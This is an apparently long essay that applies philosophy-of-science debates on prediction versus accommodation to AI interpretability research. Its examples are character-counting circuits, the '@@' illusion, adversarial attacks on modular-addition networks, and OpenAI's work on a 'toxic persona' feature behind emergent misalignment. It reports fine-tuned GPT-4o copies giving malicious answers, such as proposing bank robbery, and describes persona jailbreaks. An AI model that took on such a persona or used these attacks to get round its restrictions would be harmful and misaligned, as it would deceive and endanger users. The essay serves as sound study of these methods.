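The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises flexibility. Suppose a straight line with two adjustable parameters scores −20 on the first term, and a curve with ten scores −14. The curve fits the readings better, but subtracting one point per parameter gives the line −22 and the curve −24, so the line should do better on new readings.

Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing her theory. If they propose the same theory, or if we can compare the Akaike scores of their theories, Penny's prediction gives her theory no advantage. But if we don't know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about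 Annie. Their predictivism is therefore weak, because prediction matters only as evidence about something else, and local, because it matters only in some cases.

In *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (2016), the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl compare Akaike's method with cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher leaves out one data point, fits the model to the others, tests it on the missing point, and repeats this for every point. With enough data, the two methods give equivalent results. Steele and Werndl interpret Akaike's penalty as an adjustment for having already used the data to fit the model. In simple cases, then, a researcher can correct for accommodation with a calculation instead of collecting new results to predict.

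This reasoning has limits. Douglas and Magnus observe that it concerns the step from measurements to a pattern, whereas scientists also want to know whether a theory explains the pattern. Counting parameters also fails if someone builds a very simple model to match data they have already seen. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* concludes that the method works only when researchers have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model, which brings back Keynes's point about prior reasons. In machine learning, the link between complexity and overfitting has come into doubt. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that models which fit noisy training data exactly can still do well on new data, contrary to the expectation that simpler models generalise better.

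Syrjänen accepts that overfitting and fudging are real problems but doubts that they justify a general preference for prediction. He argues that the advantage of prediction is usually small and can often be outweighed by a larger body of accommodated evidence. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Annie had more data than Penny when building her theory, so if Annie guarded against overfitting, her theory may well be the better one.

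### Searching for a result

Mayo's account of severe tests explains why some ways of using data twice are harmless and others are not. She discusses a study of how infant training, including nursing, weaning and toilet training, related to later personality and behaviour. The researchers compared so many practices with so many traits that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If they had tested 20 practices against 20 traits, for example, they would have made 400 comparisons. With a 5% significance threshold, they could have expected about 20 significant results even if none of the practices had any effect.

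A researcher who picks one of those correlations and proposes that toilet training causes nail-biting has built a hypothesis from the data, as the teacher did with the class average. But the teacher's hypothesis would not have fitted if it were false, while the researcher would very probably have found some correlation to report even if none of the practices mattered. Someone who searches thousands of features in a language model for one that tracks a behaviour would likewise very probably find one, even if none of them mattered. A correct prediction about fresh data is a much more severe test, because the researcher can no longer choose which correlation to report.

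Hitchcock and Sober complained that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. In the teacher's case, she asks whether the hypothesis could fit the data even if it were false. In the infant study, she asks how often the whole procedure would find something if there were nothing to find. Mayo replied that the two versions express the same idea. Either way, the question about the whole procedure is more useful when a researcher has chosen a result from many candidates.

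### Free parameters and prior support

Worrall thinks that a theory's history matters only as a clue to its logical structure. He divides a theory into a core and the parameters it leaves free. In the sodium light example, the core is the claim that light is a wave, and the free parameter is the wavelength. Physicists use the two-slit fringes to set the wavelength, and the fringes support that value only if the wave theory already has independent support. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. A correct prediction of the one-slit result supports both the core and the specific version of the theory with that wavelength.

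Sometimes a result follows from a theory's core without setting any parameters. Seen from Earth, planets occasionally appear to reverse direction. On Copernicus's theory, observers on a moving planet should expect this as they pass other planets. Ptolemy's theory put the Earth at the centre, so astronomers had to add smaller circles to the planets' orbits and adjust them to match the reversals. Both theories fitted the reversals, but Worrall thinks they unconditionally support only Copernicus's, and that it doesn't matter that astronomers already knew about them.

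Howson thought that ordinary probability theory already explains such cases. Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally probable at the start. Theory A implies a result. Theory B has a parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result, so a scientist uses the result to choose that value. Before the result was known, this version of B was a tenth as probable as B as a whole, and so a tenth as probable as A. The result rules out the other nine versions and leaves A ten times as probable as the remaining one. This is the predictivist's answer, but it depends only on how much of B's initial probability belonged to versions that would have been wrong, regardless of who predicted anything.

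This is a more precise form of Keynes's argument, and Worrall's examples fit it well. Its practical weakness is that someone has to know that there were ten values and how likely each was. Barnes adds that people who evaluate a theory often don't know all the reasons its supporters had for it. When a credible scientist commits herself to a prediction, others can infer that she has reasons they may not have seen, and when the prediction succeeds, those reasons gain support as well. Keynes and Barnes agree that a theory's support comes from the reasons behind it, but they differ over whether everyone can already see those reasons.

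### The tuning of climate models

Climate science provides the closest parallel to fitting and then validating a claim about a complicated system. A climate model calculates how the atmosphere, oceans and ice change over time, but some processes, such as those in clouds, are too small or too poorly understood for it to represent directly. Scientists represent these processes with adjustable quantities, which they tune until the model agrees better with past observations. They then have to decide whether that agreement is evidence that the model is good.

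The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took a strict view in its 2013 report, which stated that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation". Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject the general rule behind this. They compare two simple models, a line y = αt + β and a curve y = αt² + β, each with random error. In both, α and β can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 versions of each model. The support that evidence E gives to the line as a whole is an average over its versions:

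P(E | line) = P(E | version 1) × P(version 1 | line) + … + P(E | version 16) × P(version 16 | line).

Suppose the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7. The line with α = 2 and β = 1 fits them exactly, while no version of the curve comes close to all three. If all versions were equally likely beforehand and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the observations favour the line over the curve by about 250 to 1. The same three observations therefore both set the line's parameters and support the core claim that the relationship is a straight line, which conflicts with a general reading of Worrall's view. Worrall would answer that two of the observations set the parameters and the third tests the line. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way can waste information about the parameters.

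Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published research. Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. Scientists were very uncertain about the effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet, so Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to estimate it. All the versions that performed best included natural influences. The temperatures also ruled out the stronger half of the range of aerosol effects considered. Steele and Werndl think both conclusions were legitimate, even though they came from the same data.

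Steele and Werndl do not conclude that tuned models deserve much confidence. Climate scientists must avoid counting data that already shaped their initial probabilities, just as a detective who suspects a wealthy visitor because of an earring at the crime scene must not count the earring again as further proof. There may also be better models that nobody has thought of, and it is very hard to say how probable the data would be if one of those were true. The future climate may also behave differently from the past. They argue that none of these problems comes from using the same data to tune and test a model, so setting some past data aside for testing would not solve them.

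Frisch (2014), in *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, defends a weak predictivism, on which successful predictions sometimes confirm a model more strongly than accommodating known results does. He counts model tuning among these cases and gives the thesis a Bayesian form. He rejects both the blanket rule that tuned quantities cannot count as evidence and Steele and Werndl's claim that tuning is simply an ordinary test of hypotheses.

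The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Steele and Werndl accept that some tuning makes implausible adjustments to offset a model's other errors, and that the better fit must then be weighed against the lost plausibility. Their calculation works if someone can list the versions of a model and say how plausible each was before the data came in. With a real climate model, people may not agree on how much tuning was done. The climate modeller Isaac Held has said of the twentieth-century temperature record that "all models have tuned it". But a climate scientist writing on the blog RealClimate (2016) doubts that the tuning was precise, since the warming trends that one set of models gave for that century ranged from 0.25°C to 1.17°C. An outsider who cannot settle this has good reason to give extra weight to results that came in after the scientists finished the model.

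### When the method is visible

Hitchcock and Sober describe a woman, Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape measure, reads about 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She fitted her conclusion to the data, but guessing the width first would not have made it more credible, because everyone knows how a tape measure works and can see that she could not have fudged the result.

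Most people in the dispute can agree on why Marsha's case is easy. Collins argued against the value of prediction but accepted that learning that a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure. Syrjänen would rather judge a theory by its own properties, such as how specific its predictions are and how much they cover, but still allows prediction a modest advantage in limited circumstances. Lipton, Hitchcock and Sober all treat prediction mainly as a sign that nobody fudged or overfitted the theory. White is the main exception, since he thinks prediction would keep some value even for a fully informed observer, though Douglas and Magnus point out that scientists are never fully informed.

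On this shared view, the value of a prediction depends on how much readers can see of how a claim was developed. If an engineer publishes every feature she considered, every label she tried and every setting she changed, readers can estimate how easily she could have found a good fit by chance. More often, readers see only one feature, its label and a few examples chosen to illustrate it. They are then in much the same position as someone who knows that Penny predicted her data and Annie did not, but has seen neither theory.

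## Circuit analyses that predicted outputs on new prompts

A circuit is a group of components in a network that together carry out a computation, such as counting characters or matching brackets. Someone who understands a circuit correctly should be able to predict which inputs will make it fail, then test the model on them.

Researchers first made such predictions with image models. In 2019, a team from Google and OpenAI used activation atlases, which are maps of the features a network has learned, to work out that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale could make a classifier label it a great white shark. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found neurons in a model called CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and showed that CLIP would classify an apple with a paper "iPod" label stuck to it as an iPod.

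### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The clearest case in a language model involves predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model trained on them learns to predict a newline, the character that ends a line, in roughly the right place. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this.

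The model has to keep track of how many characters are on the current line, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Its input contains none of this directly, because the model receives each token as a number that doesn't indicate the token's length.

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, a passage about choosing a metal has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the passage were about tin, the word "tin" would fit on the same line.

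The counting depends on attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head divides its attention among the tokens so far and copies more from those that get more attention. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the newline just before them. After a certain number of tokens, s, it starts to spread its attention over at most the r most recent tokens instead. The share of attention on the newline therefore depends on how far along the line the current token is.

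The head converts this share into a rough number of characters. Tokens have about four characters on average, so if all the attention is on the newline, the head's output represents about 4 × s characters. If none is on the newline, the line must already have at least s + r tokens, and the output represents about 4 × (s + r) characters. A head with s = 5 and r = 10, for example, would separate lines of about 20 characters from lines of about 60. The head also adjusts its estimate when the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

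One head gives only a rough count, but the model adds up the outputs of heads with different values of s and r. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%. Other heads then compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Later features combine this estimate with the length of the next word, and promote a newline if the word is too long to fit.

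Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. When they removed the directions that carry the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a newline. They could also change whether the model broke the line after "called" by replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for a different count.

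### Inserting "@@" in ordinary text

Gurnee and colleagues looked at the counting heads on a wider range of text to find out what else the heads did. Some of the text was git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file and mark the start of each block of changes with "@@". Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This may be useful in a diff, where the line that matters can begin after the marker.

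It also suggested a way to mislead the model in text that has nothing to do with code. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" in the passage about aluminum without changing the length of its lines. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newlines, and the model no longer reliably predicted a newline. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

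To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same positions. Half of these repeated one character, as "@@" does. The model had originally given a newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this moderately, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. Repeating a character made no clear difference. A few strings disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these looked like code or delimiters: two backticks, a backtick and a comma, ">>", "}}", ";|", "||" and "@@".

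The strings that drew the most attention away from the newlines in the counting heads also tended to change the newline's probability the most. The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, regardless of the order of the options.

This is a prediction about the unmodified model's output on a new input, which is the most demanding kind on the earlier checklist. It is also use-novel, because the account of the counting heads came from ordinary wrapped text and the clue about "@@" came from diffs.

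Gurnee and colleagues are less clear about what they predicted in advance. They write that the heads became distracted "as predicted", but they introduce the effect on the output as a question and give no expected size or direction. The direction isn't obvious from the mechanism. If the heads measured finished lines from "@@", those lines would seem narrower, and the model should break the current line sooner. If they counted the current line from "@@", it would seem to have more room, and the model should break it later. A prediction that the string would somehow disrupt the newline could have fit either result.

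The success may be less surprising than the odds of a random guess suggest. Seven of the 180 strings are listed as strongly disruptive, so a random pick would find one of them about 4% of the time. But someone who had never looked inside the model could reason that code delimiters make a passage look less like wrapped prose, and so weaken the model's prediction that its lines end at 50 characters. That person might well have tried "}}" or "||", and possibly "@@".

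The link between attention and output is evidence against this rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because recognising code could both redirect the heads' attention and make a newline less likely by some other route. The researchers also measured attention on the same prompts as the outputs, so the link is a correlation they found afterwards. A better test would rank new strings by how strongly the heads attend to them in real code, then use the ranking to predict which will disrupt newline prediction in ordinary prose. Strings that look like code but don't redirect the heads' attention would be especially informative.

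The researchers report all 180 comparison strings together, so the number of attempts there is unusually clear. It is less clear whether they tried other candidates besides "@@". They describe finding "@@" and trying it, and mention no failed candidates, but they had not registered a plan that would let a reader check this.

### Repetitions in open models

The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, so outsiders cannot examine its heads. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the newlines. Gemma-2 models got 71% to 78% of them right, while GPT-2 models got 12% to 20%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 64%, far more than the largest GPT-2 model, which has more parameters, so size was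 not the main reason for the difference.

Sinii and Balagansky could also read the position in the line from the models' activations with a linear probe, and they found sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular positions. The signal was usually strongest a few layers later than in Claude. Automatically generated labels for the features often sounded plausible but left out that the features track position. The replication supports the claim that many models represent a character count, but it does not cover the attention heads that do the counting, the interventions or the "@@" test.

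Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested a prediction about line breaks in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The character count in the model's activations follows an irregular helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. If the model uses this helix to count, making it more regular should improve the line breaks. They trained the model only to make the helix more regular, without rewarding correct newlines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the right outputs.

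This fairly bold prediction succeeded, but it concerned a retrained model. Substituting an ideal helix into the original model did not produce the same improvement, so the retraining must have changed something besides the helix.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the "@@" test. Typing the same string into an open model would not be enough to repeat it, because that model's counting heads might attend to different strings. Researchers would have to find those heads and test which strings disrupt their attention before choosing what to insert.

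### The known-answer circuit

Seven months before the line-breaking study, many of the same researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They used attribution graphs to propose how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs tasks ranging from addition to medical diagnosis, then tested the proposals by steering. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of steering, so they could not choose labels to suit the results.

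One of these mechanisms concerns when the model declines to answer for lack of information. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Another group of features, for unknown names, strengthened them. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesised that features for familiar people and topics must normally switch the "can't answer" features off, or the model would never answer anything.

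The researchers then made a graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model correctly answers with "Basketball". Based on their earlier internal findings, they expected the "can't answer" features to be weak or inactive and "known answer" features to be suppressing them, and the graph showed both.

The researchers then tried steering the model by changing the strength of these features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown names" features on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse to answer, although the proposed circuit implied that it might.

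Steering also had to be much stronger than the features' activation on the original questions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The same problem arose in another experiment, where they used steering to change a request for an antonym into one for a synonym. Steering began to work at about four times the features' natural activation, and they used six times.

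Some agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic. The steering technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

The circuit also seems to explain a real error. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one. They suspected that Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features even though the model had not learned about any of his papers. Several of these features were indeed active, though more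 weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues had already seen the hallucinated answer when they used the circuit to explain it. They predicted which features would be active, but not the wrong answer itself.

They could have used this finding to predict behaviour by collecting names that activate the "known answer" features, excluding anyone whose papers the model can recall, and forecasting that the model would invent papers for the rest. The black-box baseline would be a forecast based on fame alone, since someone without access to the model's internals could guess that it is more likely to invent an answer about a person it has often read about. A forecast based on the features would have to identify which of two equally famous people the model would invent a paper for.

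The known-answer case is therefore mixed evidence. The researchers derived the central hypothesis from the Batkin graph before they made the Jordan graph, but the successful tests concern internal readings and steering. Finding these features was also not very surprising, because an earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues had found features for known and unknown entities in other models. Lindsey and colleagues report that "most" of their experiments on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features gave the expected result, and they describe one that did not.

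### Addition features in unexpected places

The addition features come closer to a discovery that nobody would have made from outputs. When the model completes "36+59=", one feature in its graph responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes features for answers ending in 5. The model's explanation of its method was that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, with no mention of anything like this.

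Lindsey and colleagues then searched ordinary text for the same feature and found it active in passages with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which each observation took about 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where an observation had begun at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. Another was a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, and the year before its first volume was 1959. The model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959, which again adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

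These passages are quite surprising, but the researchers noticed them while browsing and did not predict them. They then looked for an addition that would explain each one. A table full of numbers will often contain a 6 and a 9, so the explanations could have come partly from the search. The label did restrict what counted as success, however, because the next number had to end in 5.

In an intervention on the *Polymer* reference, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8. The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. If steering had only disturbed the last digit, and the nine other digits had been equally likely, the chance of getting an 8 would have been one in nine. This is a better test than counting any change as success, but it is one steering experiment on one reference.

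*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar case in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the same group of components to add numbers and to calculate weekdays and months. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Steering this calculation changes the month that the model gives, but the researchers had to increase the relevant activations to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete.

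Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to represent the numbers in month questions more regularly, which raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the improved number representations into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3%, which also suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

### Rhymes, capitals and the number of attempts

Most reports of attribution-graph cases cover only one or two prompts. An experiment on rhyming poems is more informative because Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate. In the graph for a couplet about a carrot, features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with it. They had instead expected the model to improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

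If the model was planning its rhymes, inserting a different planned word should change how the line ends. Researchers tested this on a random sample of 25 poems by inserting features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Because they intervened on the model, this result does not show how often it plans on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their tools had failed to detect the planning.

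A simpler example is a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A general effect of steering would be unlikely to produce the particular city predicted. But for places other than US states, the researchers had to steer more strongly to change the answer.

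Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For most of the other prompts, they probably never had a mechanism clear enough to predict anything, so the estimate is not a success rate for predictions. Still, someone who tries to explain a new behaviour with this method should expect it to fall short more often than not.

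They also say that the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement. They did not register their hypotheses in advance or compare their success with that of people who had not seen the graphs, so they did not directly measure how much the method improves on the black-box baseline.

### A circuit that loses count of brackets

Smaller models allow more exact predictions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. This leaves each component with only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace.

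One of the circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Two are needed if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detection signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one among 10 tokens averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens and still has only two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit will classify it as flat.

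Gao and colleagues tested the complete model, not just the isolated circuit, on longer lists and found that it did fail to close them correctly. The circuit also implies the opposite error, since stray opening brackets would raise the average and make a flat list look nested. They successfully attacked the model with such distractors.

The first prediction is not very surprising, because people already expect language models to do worse on long inputs. The two together are more impressive, because both errors follow from taking an average. Someone who only expected long lists to be difficult would have no reason to predict that the model also closes too many brackets when the prompt contains a few stray ones.

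The mistake on long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, trained without forcing weights to zero. That makes the finding more useful, but it doesn't show that those models contain the same circuit. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for three of their 20 tasks, and they chose tasks that looked simple, so the method is likely to do less well on a behaviour that somebody else chooses.

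### Attacks on clock arithmetic

The most complete mechanism comes from an even simpler network that only does modular addition. It takes two whole numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number P. On a clock, for example, P is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Networks trained on this task learn to turn each number into angles. For a frequency ω = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number, the network represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can then add the angles using the identity

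cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network uses several frequencies at once, and networks that start from different random weights can learn different frequencies.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses this mechanism to predict adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. An alteration can rotate the points on the circles or change their distance from the centre. Either way, the most efficient alterations should consist of waves at the frequencies the network uses, because it mostly ignores others.

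The researchers compared this prediction with the results of projected gradient descent, a standard search that uses a network's weights to find small input changes that cause errors. The successful changes were concentrated at the predicted frequencies, and attacks built from those frequencies worked about as well as the search. The researchers could also predict whether an attack on one network would work on another from how many frequencies the two networks shared.

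*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) had already reported that successful attacks on such networks match the networks' frequencies. In one example, an attack built from the frequencies needed an alteration of size 0.22 to succeed, compared with 0.17 for gradient search, 0.97 for changing one entry of the input, and 2.04 for random noise. The mechanism therefore gave a much better attack than the naive methods, but a slightly worse one than gradient search, which uses the weights but doesn't require understanding the mechanism.

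The 2026 paper adds a prediction about adversarial training, which means training a network on altered inputs to make it more robust. If attacks work by corrupting a few frequencies, a network should become harder to attack by spreading its calculation over more of them, and the researchers found that it did. In the 2025 paper, which tested a related defence, the extra training made networks much better at resisting small alterations, but larger ones still succeeded through the same weakness.

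The prediction about which attacks transfer is the most telling because the black-box baseline, which uses only past outputs, gives almost no basis for making it. Two networks that answer every ordinary addition correctly have identical past outputs. Yet in the 2025 experiments, none of the attacks on one network worked on networks with different frequencies. This could be predicted by reading the frequencies from the networks' weights, but not from their answers alone.

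However, the conditions were exceptionally favourable, because researchers had already described the algorithm in detail and the network does only one thing. The altered inputs are also artificial. A network of this kind receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number's position. The attacks add small amounts throughout the list, creating inputs that no valid pair of numbers would produce. The equivalent in a chatbot would be to alter the numbers behind the tokens, which a user who can only type text cannot do.

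## Persona features and emergent misalignment

Researchers who study emergent misalignment use features inside a large language model to try to tell whether training has made it broadly harmful, or will do so. This is closer to what safety work needs than studying a network that only does clock arithmetic, because such a network has very little behaviour to predict.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned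 copies of the model on each. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. Copies fine-tuned on correct answers did not change in this way.

### Finding the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts from Betley's team, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each coherent answer from 1 to 5 for malicious intent. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5.

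The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on any one token. They expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training, so they used the same autoencoder for all the fine-tuned copies.

They then ran the 44 prompts through the original model and through nine misaligned copies, eight of them fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. For each feature i they calculated

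Δᵢ = (average activation of i after fine-tuning) − (average activation of i before).

They averaged Δᵢ over the nine copies, ranked the features from the largest increase down, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate feature at one fixed strength and graded its answers. They tried the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each, and for each feature used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly at these strengths, and the strongest of these was number 10 in the original ranking.

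Finally, the researchers worked out what feature 10 represents. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, and especially on those in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Its activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the feature made GPT-4o talk like a comically evil villain, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

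This suggests how narrow fine-tuning could have broad effects. A model trained on web text learns to imitate many characters, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes them more likely, including a nasty character, and that character's other habits come with it. Wang and colleagues checked one part of this explanation by steering the original model towards the toxic persona. This made the wrong answers in the training sets more probable and almost all the sets of correct answers less probable.

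### What the search had already used

Wang and colleagues chose these ten features by ranking features on prompts meant to elicit misaligned behaviour, in models that showed it, and keeping those that produced it under steering. It is therefore unsurprising that steering GPT-4o with them makes it misaligned. The experiment shows that the directions can cause misalignment, but it does not confirm a prediction.

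When the researchers steered the misaligned copies away from these features, the copies became less misaligned. This was a successful prediction about an intervention if the researchers did not use suppression to choose the ten features. It is unclear whether they did, because they list it as a selection criterion in their general description of the method but mention only steering the original model in their detailed account of the selection.

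The toxic persona feature also separated aligned from misaligned copies without error. In its announcement of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI captions the chart of this result with the claim that the feature's change in activation "can predict emergent misalignment". Here "predict" means "classify", because the researchers had already fine-tuned and graded every model on the chart, and the models are of the same kind as those they used to select the feature for the list.

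With millions of features, some will perfectly separate a small number of models by luck. If there were nine misaligned and nine aligned models, and every feature varied at random, each feature would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of ranking all the misaligned models above all the aligned ones. We would then expect about 43 of the 2.1 million features to do so. Luck is not a serious explanation of the toxic persona feature, because steering with that feature also works. But the perfect separation adds less to the steering evidence than it seems to.

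Models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test, because they were not used in the ranking. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, including these. The result is use-novel, but it has little functional novelty, because the subtle advice covered the same eight fields and its bad answers were written using the same method.

After fine-tuning on human-written answers to maths, coding and general questions, some copies of GPT-4o scored as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature hardly rose. The researchers concluded that this was probably a separate effect, partly because the feature had stayed low. But if a low reading were enough to exclude a case, no case could count against the feature as a predictor of misalignment. Their better reasons were that flawed and correct human data had nearly the same effect, and that the copies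 that scored as misaligned had also become incoherent. Still, an auditor who monitored only this feature would have missed these copies.

### A signal at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. The researchers suggest that monitoring features could reveal undesirable behaviour earlier than standard tests do.

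But the models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned. The misalignment appeared in other models, which the researchers had trained separately on a higher percentage of bad data. The signal was early only in that it appeared at a lower percentage than the misalignment did.

A measurement of one model can still support a prediction about another. An engineer who examined the models trained on 5% bad answers could have predicted that a larger share would cause misalignment. She could have predicted this without the feature, because earlier experiments had already shown that training sets made up entirely of bad answers cause misalignment and sets of correct answers do not, so the misalignment score had to start rising somewhere in between. Predicting where would be more useful, but the feature's first appearance doesn't help with that. It rose at 5% for both kinds of data, although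 one caused misalignment at 25% and the other only at 75%.

The feature rose at 5%, but the main test found no misalignment in those models. The rise could be a false alarm, or the feature may have detected something real that the test missed. A model that gives a malicious answer 3 times in 1,000 has about a 1 in 20 chance of giving none in 1,000 attempts. A model may also misbehave in ways that the 44 prompts don't cover. When the researchers ran a wider set of tests on the code models, the tendency to write insecure code rose above its baseline before broader misalignment did. Another possibility is that the feature only reflects the presence of bad answers in the training data, in which case it would detect bad data well but predict behaviour poorly.

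After retraining, a model can also have a raised toxic persona feature but almost no measured misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the misaligned code model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5% within 35 steps, but the feature did not return to its original level. To find out how often a raised feature is a false alarm, someone could collect models with a raised feature and a score of 0%, sample many more answers from each, and compare them with models in which the feature had stayed low.

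### A model that learned to cheat

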